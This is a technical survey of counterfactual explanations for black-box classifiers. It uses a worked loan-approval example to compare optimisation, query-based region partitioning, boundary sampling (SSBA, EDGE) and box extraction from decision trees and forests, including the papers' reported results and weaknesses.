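# Counterfactual explanations of black-box classifiers: partition-and-search compared with perturbation search, LIME, SHAP and rules

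## Counterfactual explanations and what a black box can be asked

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how an input would have had to differ for a classifier to put it in another class. A classifier is a function that takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and debt, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "reject". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the now-standard example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

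Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in a paper written during a dispute over whether European data protection law contains a right to explanation. The idea is older. Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the philosophers Stalnaker and Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues interpreted the closest possible world as the smallest change to a classifier's input. They also acknowledged an earlier method by Martens and Provost as a technical forerunner. It looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling the page "adult".

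The "black box" in the 2017 paper's title is a model whose workings are hidden or unreadable, but whose outputs an outsider can obtain for chosen inputs. A bank may keep its model secret, or it may publish every number in the model without helping readers understand it. Even the paper's toy neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, had 941 weights. In both cases the outsider can still make queries, each consisting of one input sent to the model and the output it returns.

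Explanations of such models are either global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs, or on average, while a local explanation accounts for one output. Counterfactuals are local, so advice that fits one rejected applicant may be useless to another.

### The nearest approved applicant

Suppose that income and debt each run from 0 to 8, and that a bank's classifier approves a loan only if income is at least 5 and debt is at most 3. The rule is hidden. An applicant with income 3 and debt 5, the point (3, 5), is rejected and wants to know what would have changed the decision.

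The applicant's point is the factual, written x. A counterfactual x′ is a point that the classifier f puts in another class, and the usual problem is to find the nearest one:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d is some measure of distance. With only two classes the condition leaves no choice of outcome. With more, the person asking can name the class wanted, y′, and require f(x′) = y′, which is how Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write it.

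In the loan example, the approved points form a rectangle in the corner of high income and low debt. Its two inner edges are the decision boundary, the set of points where the model's decision changes. One edge runs along income 5, from debt 0 to debt 3, and the other runs along debt 3, from income 5 to income 8. Every point in the rectangle has an income at least 2 higher than the applicant's and a debt at least 2 lower. The point (5, 3) makes only these minimum changes, so it is the nearest counterfactual, at a straight-line distance of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

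Changing income or debt alone never reverses the rejection here. The bank still rejects the applicant even if income rises to 8 while debt stays at 5, or if debt falls to 0 while income stays at 3. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The formula may not give a unique nearest counterfactual, since several points can tie. A nearest one may also not exist. If the bank required an income strictly above 5, then 5.1 would qualify, 5.01 would be closer, and some other qualifying income would always be closer still. In practice, people settle for a point just past the boundary.

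### What counts as near

The formula leaves the distance d open, and the choice can strongly affect which counterfactual is closest. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so (5, 3) is 2 + 2 = 4 from the applicant. For the bank's rule, (5, 3) is closest under either distance, because both values must change and (5, 3) changes each as little as possible.

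Under a different rule, the bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 2. The applicant at (3, 5) can now qualify by raising income to 7, cutting debt to 1, or doing some of both to reach (5, 3). Under L1, all three changes have distance 4. Under L2, the combined change is shortest, at 2.83 against 4, because squaring makes one large change add more to the distance than two moderate ones. If the bank counts a unit of income half as much as a unit of debt, the L1 tie breaks and raising income alone becomes the shortest change, at distance 2. L1 tends to leave most features unchanged once their weights differ.

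Weights are hard to avoid, since features come in different units. Wachter and colleagues showed how badly things can go without them. They trained their small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be exactly average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With the raw squared L2 distance, the search proposed an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6. A point of grade average cost no more than a point on the exam, although grade averages span a far smaller range. Scaling each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation brought the proposal to 3.5 and 33.1. The distance that they recommended as a first choice left the grade average alone and lowered only the exam score, to 32.4. It is a weighted L1:

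d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of the absolute differences between people's values in the data and the feature's median. Changing a feature that varies widely in the population adds little to the distance, and a few extreme cases hardly affect the scale.

Race caused a separate problem because the data code it as 0 or 1, but the unconstrained search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result fixed this. For data that mix numbers and categories, *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on an R package of that name, offers the Gower distance. This distance is the average difference across features, where a numerical difference is a fraction of the feature's range and a categorical difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

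### Five criteria, and where they pull apart

Nearness is only one desirable property of a counterfactual. Researchers have settled on a handful of criteria, though the names vary somewhat. *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022) gives the fullest definitions.

Validity is whether the model really gives x′ the other class. One query settles it. Across many counterfactuals, researchers report the share that pass.

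Proximity is how small d(x, x′) is, under whichever distance the method uses.

Sparsity is how few features differ between x and x′. *NICE* (2021) points out that this is itself a distance, the L0 distance, but a rough one, because it treats small and huge changes to a feature the same. Sparsity is desirable because people follow short explanations more easily.

Plausibility is how much x′ resembles real data. Guidotti requires that its values stay within the range seen in a reference population and that x′ not be an outlier there. Researchers measure plausibility in several ways, such as the distance to the nearest real cases. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore real examples and so does poorly on inputs unlike them. These measures are all proxies, and researchers don't agree on what makes a counterfactual plausible.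 According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), one camp thinks people find a counterfactual plausible when it is close to the original, while another judges plausibility by how well the counterfactual represents its domain.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person concerned could make the changes. The simplest version divides features into those that may change and those that may not, such as race or country of birth. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) adds features that can change in only one direction, such as age, which can only increase. If the applicant at (3, 5) cannot reduce the debt, no actionable counterfactual exists, and a sound method should return nothing. Whether to require actionability depends on who will use the explanation. An applicant cannot act on a counterfactual that changes only their age or race,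 but it shows an auditor that the model's decision depends on that feature.

Proximity and plausibility often conflict. Verma and colleagues open their account of the criteria with a picture of this conflict, in which one path from the factual takes a short route over the boundary and ends where there are no data, while a longer path stays among real cases. In the loan example, suppose the bank's records contain almost nobody near (5, 3), and the customers with approved loans cluster around (7, 1). The nearest counterfactual is (5, 3), at a distance of 2.83, and (7, 1) is twice as far away, at 5.66. Both are valid. Reaching (5, 3) requires a smaller change from the applicant, but (7, 1) describes a kind of customer the bank has seen, so the model's prediction there is based on some data.

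Freiesleben explains that the same minimisation produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gets them wrong. Image classifiers are the extreme case, because an adversarial image scores perfectly on validity and very well on proximity but explains almost nothing to the person looking at it.

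Changing fewer features can also mean moving farther from the original input. Under the bank's alternative rule, the L2-nearest point (5, 3) changes two features, and changing only one requires a move of 4 units instead of 2.83. The common remedy is to add penalties to the objective, one for each feature changed and another for straying from the data, and to minimise the sum. This makes the problem computable, but someone still has to choose the weights that set the trade-off between these aims. Guidotti advises deciding what "minimal" means only once it is clear what the explanation is for, which seems right.

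### Labels, scores and full access

How hard the minimisation is depends on what a query brings back.

The most limited access is to class labels only. *Label Forensics* (2025) studies text classifiers under this restriction, where the investigator gets a hard label for each input, with no confidence score or probability, and cannot see parameters or gradients. Labels are enough to check validity and, by repeated halving, to locate the boundary between two points with different labels. For example, the bank rejects (3, 5) and approves (6, 0). It rejects the midpoint (4.5, 2.5), so the crossing lies in the second half of the line. It approves the midpoint of that half, (5.25, 1.25), and a few more queries close in on (5, 1.67). That point is on the boundary, but it is 3.89 from the applicant, much farther than the nearest boundary point. A label shows which side of the boundary a point is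 on but not which way to move, since every small change around (3, 5) also returns "reject".

If a model returns scores, they show which direction to search in. When a slightly higher income raises the probability of approval from 0.20 to 0.22, the searcher knows that income helps before any decision has flipped. Changing each feature slightly in turn and recording the change in score gives an estimate of the gradient, the list of rates at which the score responds to each feature. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) builds explanations on gradients estimated from queries alone. The simplest method, changing one feature at a time, needs one query per feature plus one for the starting point for every estimate, which is burdensome for an image with hundreds of pixels.

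A method with access to the full model can compute the gradient directly if the model is differentiable. If the model is linear, or made of linear pieces, a mathematical solver can find a counterfactual with a guarantee that no nearer one exists. Anyone who could read the bank's rule would find (5, 3) without any queries. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) argues on these grounds for methods tailored to each type of model wherever access permits, because finding good counterfactuals for a black box can be very difficult.

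A gradient reveals more about a model than a label does. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that an algorithm that can query gradients can learn a certain two-layer neural network outright, with a number of queries that does not grow with the number of input features. In their experiments, reconstruction from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than reconstruction from predictions. The owner of a secret model therefore has a motive to return as little as possible.

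Methods that need only queries are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any classifier. Their efficiency is best measured in queries, since each one may take time or money or count against a limit set by the owner. *ACE* (2025), a recent method of this type, is presented mainly as a way to reduce the number of model evaluations.

### Facts about the model

A counterfactual explanation describes what the classifier f returns at x′, which may not match what is true in the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, you would not trust him" correctly explains the belief, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, the bank's classifier approves the point (5, 3), but this doesn't show whether people with income 5 and debt 3 repay their loans.

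A counterfactual also doesn't show what would happen if the applicant set out to reach it. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give the example of a bank that grants a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. For an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, the single-feature counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of what they earn. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. The raise in the counterfactual is two and a half times as large as the one needed. The listed change can also be too small. If a model predicts a better yield at a higher altitude with all else equal, a farm that moves its rice paddy uphill also gets colder air, and the predicted gain may vanish. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the listed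 changes is sure to lead to the counterfactual point only if no other feature depends on the ones changed.

Wachter and colleagues had anticipated the complaint. They replied that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and that one important use of counterfactuals is to help people spot mistakes in their own records, where an error in one entry need not affect the others. This is a fair defence of counterfactuals as descriptions of a model, but a much weaker defence of them as advice. Advice also depends on the bank still using the same classifier when the applicant reapplies.

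Even as a description of the classifier, a single counterfactual gives little information. In the law school experiment, the nearest counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. Those for white students left race unchanged, but this does not show that the network ignored race, since the same network produced both results. In the loan example, the point (5, 3) is the L2-nearest counterfactual under both the bank's actual rule and the alternative rule that income exceed debt by 2, at the same distance of 2.83. An applicant who knows only that point cannot tell which rule the bank applies. One more query, at (7, 5), would distinguish them, because the actual rule rejects that point and the alternative approves it.

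## Dividing the input space by queries and searching the regions

An applicant who receives the point (5, 3) learns about one spot in the bank's rule, and the next applicant needs a new search. Becker, Burkart and colleagues (2021), in *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed doing most of the work beforehand. Their method queries the model throughout the input space, divides the space into labelled regions and stores them. To explain a decision, it finds the region containing the input and searches outward for the nearest region with a different label. It needs class labels and the range of each feature, but no scores or training data.

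### From queries to labelled regions

A region is a box in the input space, defined by one interval per feature. The first box covers the whole space, or any part the user wants to map. The method then repeats two steps, division and labelling.

Dividing a box cuts each of its intervals in half. With D features, this makes 2ᴰ smaller boxes, so three features give eight.

The method labels each new box by querying the model at random points inside it. If the model assigns every point the same class, the box takes that class as its label and the method never divides it again. If the classes differ, a decision boundary must run through the box, so the method labels it "uncertain" and divides it further. The method stops when no uncertain boxes remain or the divisions reach a preset depth. Boxes that are still mixed at that depth stay uncertain. A tree records which box each smaller box came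 from.

In the loan example, the first round cuts both income and debt at 4 and makes four squares. The bank rejects everyone in three of them. The fourth, with income 4–8 and debt 0–4, contains all the approvals, which fill 9 of its 16 units of area. Ten random points there would all return the same answer only about three times in a thousand, so the method almost certainly labels this square uncertain. The second round cuts it at income 6 and debt 2. If the method stops at this depth, seven regions remain:

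| Income | Debt | Share the bank approves | Likely label | Distance from (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 4–8 | 0% | reject | 0 (contains the applicant) |
| 0–4 | 0–4 | 0% | reject | 1 |
| 4–8 | 4–8 | 0% | reject | 1 |
| 4–6 | 2–4 | 25% | uncertain | 1.41 |
| 4–6 | 0–2 | 50% | uncertain | 3.16 |
| 6–8 | 2–4 | 50% | uncertain | 3.16 |
| 6–8 | 0–2 | 100% | approve | 4.24 |

The two rounds created eight boxes, so at ten samples each the map cost 80 queries.

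### From the factual's region to a counterfactual

Before searching, the method links every pair of final regions that share a border, which requires no further queries. It numbers the children of each divided box in binary, with one digit per feature, 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. Two children of the same box are neighbours exactly when their numbers differ in one digit. If a region lies at the edge of its parent box, the algorithm climbs the tree until it finds a larger box with a neighbour on that side, then descends to the final regions along the border.

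The method uses the same numbering to find the region that contains the factual. At each level of the tree, it checks whether each feature lies in the lower or upper half of the current region and moves to the matching child. The applicant at (3, 5) has an income in the lower half and a debt in the upper half, so the method moves to the region with income 0–4 and debt 4–8.

The search ends immediately if the factual's own region is uncertain or carries another class's label, which can happen when the samples miss the factual's class. In both cases, at least one sample in the region received a different class from the factual. Otherwise, the method lists the neighbouring regions in order of their distance from the factual and takes the closest. If that region has the factual's label, the method adds its neighbours to the list, sorts again and takes the next closest. The search ends when it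 reaches a region with a different label. The procedure resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths in a graph, except that it measures distance in the input space rather than along the links.

Here the applicant's two neighbouring regions are both at a distance of 1 and labelled "reject". Their neighbours include the region with income 4–6 and debt 2–4, whose closest corner is at a distance of 1.41. This region is uncertain, so the search stops there.

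An uncertain region must contain at least one approved sample from the labelling step. Suppose it is (5.8, 2.6), at a distance of 3.69 from the applicant. This sample is already a counterfactual. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the line between the sample and the applicant, finds a closer one at about (5.33, 3.0), at distance 3.07. The nearest possible counterfactual, (5, 3), is at distance 2.83.

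A user who wants several counterfactuals can let the search continue and take one from each region it finds. Users can also change the distance measure without rebuilding the map, because the labels don't depend on it. Becker and colleagues suggest giving heavier weights to features that are hard to change and infinite weights to those that cannot change.

### Certainly valid, not certainly nearest

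The binary search always keeps one end of its interval at a point that the model put in another class, and the method returns that point. The result is therefore a valid counterfactual even if every region has the wrong label, provided that the model is deterministic and has not changed since the search.

The distance has no such guarantee, because a binary search checks only points on the line between the factual and the sample. In the example, the search reaches (5, 3) only if the sample lies on the diagonal through (3, 5) and (5, 3), which a random point almost never does. The answer can lie anywhere from 2.83 to 3.61 from the factual, depending on which approved point the labelling step drew in that region.

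Searching the regions in order of distance can also miss the nearest counterfactual. The distance to a region is the distance to its closest point, and in an uncertain region that point may have the same class as the factual. In the example, the region came first because its corner (4, 4) is at a distance of 1.41, but the bank rejects (4, 4), and the closest approved point in the region is twice as far away. A slightly farther region could have held a nearer counterfactual, and the search would have stopped before reaching it.

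One repair would be to continue until the next region is farther away than the best counterfactual found so far. After finding (5.33, 3.0) at a distance of 3.07, the search could safely stop, because every other region that might contain approvals is at least 3.16 away. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) applies this stopping rule to regions read exactly from tree-based models, where it guarantees an optimal result. The guarantee is much weaker when labels are inferred from samples, because a region labelled "reject" may still contain approvals.

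The loss also affects what an applicant can conclude about nearby points. If a counterfactual is the nearest one, every point closer to the factual has the factual's class, a fact used in a proof in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). An applicant who knows that the minimum distance is 2.83 therefore knows that the bank rejects everyone closer than that to (3, 5). An applicant given (5.33, 3.0), which is 3.07 away, would be wrong to conclude the same for that distance, because the bank approves (5, 3), which is closer.

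Random sampling also makes the counterfactuals less sparse. A random sample usually differs from the factual in every feature, and the binary search shrinks all the differences in proportion without removing any. Becker and colleagues use templates to turn their results into sentences. In their sample sentence, an applicant's income rises from 5,000 to 6,000, the credit requested falls from 11,000 to 10,000, and age stays at 25, which a randomly sampled point would rarely match.

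### What ten samples miss

Becker and colleagues used ten samples per region in all their tests. If a share p of a region belongs to a minority class, n random samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten samples therefore miss a 5% minority 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If all ten samples receive the same class, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only minorities larger than about 26%. To reduce the chance of missing a minority to one in twenty, a region needs 59 samples for a 5% minority and 299 for a 1% minority.

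Mistakes in the first round do the most harm, because the regions are largest then and the method never returns to a region it has labelled. Suppose the bank also runs a small scheme that approves applicants with income 3–4 and debt 4–4.8. These approvals fill 5% of the applicant's own first-round square, and the nearest counterfactual is now (3, 4.8), a reduction in debt of 0.2. Six times in ten, the samples miss the scheme and the method labels the whole square "reject", so the applicant receives a suggestion at a distance of about 3 instead.

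Becker and colleagues see a possible benefit in missing small regions. Classifiers can have small pockets in which they assign a class without support from the training data. Laugel and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified only if a continuous path, all within the counterfactual's class, connects it to a training example of that class. A coarse map will often miss unjustified pockets. However, random sampling cannot distinguish a stray pocket from a deliberate scheme, and if a sample lands in a stray pocket, the method may return that point as its counterfactual. Becker and colleagues did not test how often the method misses stray pockets or returns points from them.

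### The cost of each added feature

The number of regions is the more serious limit. One division creates 4 regions with two features but 16,384 with fourteen, and labeling ten samples in each of the 16,384 takes 163,840 queries. If every region turned out mixed, the second round would create about 268 million regions, each still spanning a quarter of every feature's range.

Decision trees also divide the input space into regions with constant answers. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) bounds the error of a tree with |T| nodes by a multiple of |T|^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. Halving the bound therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many nodes. Since this is an upper bound, a particular model may be much easier to approximate, for example if only a few of its features matter.

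Becker and colleagues propose several ways to make the method more efficient but test none of them. The method could divide only along important features, since cutting a box along one feature makes two children instead of 2ᴰ. It could place cuts near the decision boundary instead of always in the middle. Several machines could label different regions at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of queries. The method could also leave out protected attributes such as sex, which they say would keep those attributes unchanged in the counterfactuals. This works only if every sample has the factual's value for the attribute, so the user would need a separate map for each value.

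### Tests on five data sets

Becker and colleagues compared their method with Wachter and colleagues' method, which starts a new optimisation for each factual. They used Moons, an artificial data set of two interlocking half-circles, and four real data sets: blood donors (Transfusion), ship passengers (Titanic), wines and census records (Adult). Distances are straight-line and calculated over normalised features. The tables give no unit of time, but the numbers are plausible as seconds. The last column below is the setup time divided by the time saved per explanation, rounded up.

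| Data set (features) | Depth | Distance: regions | Distance: Wachter | Setup (s) | Time per explanation: regions (s) | Time per explanation: Wachter (s) | Explanations that repay the setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (2) | 2 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.042 | 0.0007 | 0.52 | 1 |
| | 3 | 0.71 | | 0.064 | 0.0009 | | 1 |
| | 4 | 0.62 | | 0.102 | 0.0008 | | 1 |
| Transfusion (4) | 2 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.305 | 0.0008 | 2.90 | 1 |
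| | 3 | 1.28 | | 1.21 | 0.0026 | | 1 |
| | 4 | 1.20 | | 11.26 | 0.0056 | | 4 |
| Titanic (6) | 2 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 3.78 | 3 |
| | 3 | 1.54 | | 209 | 0.0040 | | 56 |
| | 4 | 1.22 | | 11,934 | 0.0211 | | 3,175 |
| Wine (13) | 2 | 2.38 | 1.81 | 386 | 0.0904 | 6.96 | 57 |
| Adult (14) | 2 | 2.19 | 0.59 | 1,001 | 0.0038 | 6.91 | 145 |

Once the map is built, an explanation takes a fraction of a second, which for Adult is about 1,800 times faster than the optimisation. The time saved makes up for the time spent building the map after 145 explanations for Adult, and after roughly 3,200 for the deepest Titanic map. With two or four features, the setup time hardly matters.

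These break-even figures don't account for differences in the quality of the counterfactuals. The partition gave a shorter distance than the optimisation only for Transfusion at depth 4, and by a small margin. For Adult, its counterfactuals were nearly four times as far from the factual as the optimisation's. Greater depth helps, but setup time rises quickly. In Titanic, where each division of a box makes 64 children, setup took about 21 times as long at depth 3 as at depth 2, and about 57 times as long at depth 4 as at depth 3. At depth 4, the average counterfactual was still 63% farther away than the optimisation's. Wine and Adult have no results beyond depth 2 because, according to Becker and colleagues, setup would have taken more than an hour. They conclude that the method becomes impractical at around 12 to 15 features.

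The reported setup time for Titanic at depth 4 is 3 hours and 19 minutes, well over the one-hour limit that supposedly left the other rows empty. The list of data sets gives Moons 3 dimensions, Transfusion 5 and Titanic 7, while the table of timings gives 2, 4 and 6, perhaps because the list counts the class label as a feature. Becker and colleagues don't say what kind of classifier they trained, how many factuals they averaged over or how many queries the setup used. The direction of the results is believable because it follows from how the method works, but the exact ratios may not carry over to other models.

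### Maps and representative cases

The stored regions can also serve as a global explanation. For a model with two features, the method draws the whole input space and colours each region by its label, with uncertain regions in purple. In the loan example, the drawing would show one approved square in the corner of high income and low debt, three uncertain squares around it and "reject" everywhere else. An applicant could use it to see roughly where the bank approves loans. It would also help rule out the alternative rule about income minus debt, which approves some applicants in regions labelled "reject".

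With more than two features, a drawing can show only a two-dimensional cut. The user chooses two features to plot and fixes the others, and the plot's title lists the fixed values. Cuts around one person's values give a local picture, and cuts at several places give a rough impression of the whole model. A model with 14 features has 91 possible pairs, and each picture depends on the values of the 12 fixed features, so a feature that looks irrelevant in one cut may decide the outcome in another.

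The other global explanation is a small set of representative cases, each shown with its counterfactual. Becker and colleagues choose these cases using submodular pick, a selection procedure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published with the explanation method LIME in 2016.

Becker and colleagues tested neither form on its own, as their experiments measured only distance and time. They do not report how often a region's label agrees with the model at new points, which would be a simple check of the map, and they did not ask people to use the drawings.

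### Storing boundary points instead of regions

*Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (Sin and Toutounchian, 2025) describes a method that also prepares for all factuals in advance, but stores points on the decision boundary instead of regions. The method, Segmented Sampling for Boundary Approximation (SSBA), starts from a data set with known classes and keeps only the records that the model classifies correctly. It then draws random pairs of records from opposite classes and runs a binary search between the two, a technique taken from Vlassopoulos and colleagues (2020). To explain a decision, SSBA finds the stored point nearest to the factual and steps just across the boundary. The lookup uses a KD-tree, an index that finds nearby points without comparing all of them.

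Suppose the bank's records include rejected applicants at (4, 6) and (2, 3) and an approved one at (7, 1). The line from (4, 6) to (7, 1) crosses the boundary at (5.8, 3.0), and the line from (2, 3) to (7, 1) crosses it at (5, 1.8). The first crossing is 3.44 from the applicant at (3, 5) and the second is 3.77, so SSBA returns a point just past (5.8, 3.0). More pairs of rejected and approved applicants would probably bring that point closer to the optimum.

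The user chooses the number of pairs, which does not grow with the number of features. At the precision that Sin and Toutounchian usually chose, a thousandth of the line, each pair takes about ten queries. On an artificial data set with 50 features, SSBA produced 100,000 boundary points in 0.9 seconds on a graphics processor. A uniform grid with ten values per feature would need 10⁵⁰ points. Even with 10 features, the grid failed because it needed 745 GB of memory. With two features, a grid of 22,500 points took 28.1 seconds and found 311 boundary points, while SSBA found 100,000 in 0.3 seconds. Some of this advantage comes from the hardware, as SSBA took minutes before it ran on a graphics processor. Sin and Toutounchian also did not compare SSBA with the method of Becker and colleagues, which divides only mixed regions and is a stronger baseline than a uniform grid.

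SSBA is fast, but the stored point it returns may lie far from the factual. In a test on a neural network with two features, SSBA's counterfactuals were on average 1.532 from their factuals, compared with 1.513 for the gradient-based version of Wachter's method in the Alibi software package. On a network with 20 features, the averages were 2.195 for SSBA and 0.890 for Alibi. SSBA avoids the exponential setup, but as features are added, its stored points become sparse and its counterfactuals lie farther from the factuals.

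SSBA did better against DiCE, a package that generates several varied counterfactuals for each factual. For a logistic regression with 20 features, SSBA averaged 5.404, while DiCE's three query-only options all averaged over 10. But DiCE returned five counterfactuals per factual (100 in the two-feature test), while SSBA returned only its nearest one. The comparison appears to average over everything DiCE returned, which would put DiCE at a disadvantage because it is designed to return varied counterfactuals.

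The tests with constraints are even harder to interpret. SSBA codes categories as whole numbers, but a point partway between two records usually has fractional values for them. The method discards stored points that do not match the factual's categories, which often leaves none. It then keeps the categories fixed, allows each numerical feature to change by at most 20%, and returns the point within those limits that is closest to a stored boundary point. Sin and Toutounchian call this a "bounded" counterfactual, but it may have the same class as the factual, in which case it is not a counterfactual.

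They scored these points by their distance to the nearest boundary point that SSBA had stored. SSBA had the shorter distance on both data sets, with 2.102 against 2.190 for the best DiCE option on Adult, and 6.541 against 11.759 for Alibi on heart disease records. But SSBA, unlike the other methods, chooses its answer by minimising this distance, so the results are weak evidence of which method gives the shortest valid counterfactual. The paper's text also states several times that SSBA beats Alibi under constraints, as the table shows, but states once that SSBA does worse.

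Sin and Toutounchian prove that every stored point lies within each feature's range in the data, since the point is between two real records. That meets one of Guidotti's requirements for plausibility. The point may still be an outlier, because the line between two ordinary records can cross an area with no records. The binary search also finds only one crossing per line, even when the line enters and leaves a class several times.

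### Other ways to spend the queries

Some recent work builds regions only where they are needed instead of covering the whole space. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) describes a surrogate, a simple model that people read in place of the black box. It consists of labelled boxes that do not overlap. When an input arrives, a feature attribution method identifies the features that mattered for the prediction. The surrogate then searches for a box that is defined on only those features, contains the input and has the predicted class. If no such box exists, the surrogate updates its boxes. A box defined on, for example, three relevant features avoids the 2ᴰ problem, but the surrogate describes only the parts of the space where inputs have appeared, and it depends on the attribution method to choose the right features.

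For models with two features, following the boundary takes fewer queries than mapping the area around it. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that starts with one point on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halves the line between them until they are within a chosen tolerance ε of each other. The algorithm then draws a circle of radius ε around each point, queries a place where the circles cross and continues from there, stepping along both sides of the boundary until it returns to the start.

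In a simulated power grid with two renewable sources, one supplying up to 10 megawatts and the other up to 7, EDGE traced the limits of safe operation with 282 queries at a tolerance of 0.1 megawatts and 2,866 at 0.01. Querying a grid of points with the same spacing would take about 7,200 and 700,000 queries. Unlike ten samples that agree, each pair of points guarantees that the boundary lies within ε of both. However, EDGE follows a single boundary, so it would miss a separate pocket such as the bank's small scheme. Its use of circles also limits it to two features.

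Other methods use fewer queries by assuming something about the model's shape. *ACE* treats the classifier as a smooth hidden score with a cut-off. It estimates the score between queried points with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. With a stronger assumption, a method can prove the labels of unqueried points instead of guessing them. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) considers models whose boundary is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If such a model rejects several points, it must also reject every point between them, so a few queries can determine the label of a whole region. This inference fails for the bank's rule, which rejects (4, 0) for low income and (8, 4) for high debt but approves (6, 2), halfway between them.

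## Regions taken from decision trees

Some classifiers, such as decision trees, already consist of labelled boxes, so there is no need to infer them from samples. A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold and following the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class. Each test splits the input space along one feature, so the inputs that reach the same leaf fill a box. The bank's rule is a tree with two tests. It rejects anyone with an income below 5, then anyone remaining with a debt above 3. This gives three boxes with exact borders, whereas the sampled map of the same rule took 80 queries and left three of its seven regions uncertain.

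A random forest is a set of trees that vote. Suppose the bank replaces its rule with three trees of one test each and approves a loan when at least two of them vote for it. Tree A votes for incomes of at least 5, tree B for debts of at most 3 and tree C for debts of at most 2. The outcome can change only at one of these thresholds, so the space again falls into boxes with constant predictions:

| Income | Debt | Votes for approval | Decision |
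|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0–2 | 2 or 3 | approve |
| 5–8 | 2–3 | 2 | approve |
| 0–5 | 2–3 | 1 | reject |
| 0–8 | 3–8 | 0 or 1 | reject |

The forest approves anyone with a debt of at most 2, whatever their income, and people with slightly more debt if they earn enough. None of the three trees contains this rule on its own.

### The distance from a point to a box

Once the boxes are known, the best counterfactual is the closest point of the closest box with another class. Suppose a box's interval for feature k runs from aₖ to bₖ. The factual x misses that interval by

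δₖ = max(0, aₖ − xₖ, xₖ − bₖ),

which is 0 if xₖ already lies inside and otherwise the gap to the nearer end. L1 and L2 combine these gaps into the distance to the box in the usual way, and another measure, L∞, takes only the largest gap. The closest point, called the projection, moves each feature by its own gap.

Under the bank's original rule, the approved box has income 5–8 and debt 0–3. For the applicant at (3, 5), the income gap is max(0, 5 − 3, 3 − 8) = 2 and the debt gap is max(0, 0 − 5, 5 − 3) = 2. The distance is 4 under L1 and 2.83 under L2. The projection is (5, 3), which matches the answer found earlier by inspection.

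The forest has two approved boxes. The wide box, where debt is 0–2, is 3 away under both L1 and L2, and its projection is (3, 2). The narrow box is 2.83 away under L2 and 4 away under L1, and its projection is (5, 3). The forest's best counterfactual is therefore (5, 3) under L2 and (3, 2) under L1.

A projection changes only the features whose values lie outside the box. Under the original rule, an applicant at (6, 5) already meets the income condition and learns only that the debt must fall to 3, whereas a counterfactual found from a random sample would usually change both income and debt. The projected point lies exactly on the edge of the box, so if the trees assign that edge to the neighbouring box, the counterfactual must lie slightly further inside.

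### Extracting and searching the boxes

Real forests have too many thresholds for a table like the one above. With ten thresholds on each of nine features, the grid has 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, cells. Khouna and colleagues avoid the grid by using an earlier method called born-again trees, which rewrites a forest as one large tree that makes the same decision on every input. One version of the method finds the smallest possible number of boxes, while a faster version may leave some boxes unmerged. They chose the faster one because extra boxes slow the later search only moderately.

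Their own method, CF-Maps, then indexes each class's boxes in a KD-tree that holds boxes instead of points. The tree collects nearby boxes into groups, and those into larger groups, and stores the smallest box that encloses each group.

CF-Maps explains a decision with a branch-and-bound search. It always opens the unopened group whose enclosing box is nearest to the factual. When it reaches individual boxes, it computes their distances to the factual and records the smallest so far. It skips any group whose enclosing box is no closer than that distance, and it stops when the nearest unopened group is no closer either.

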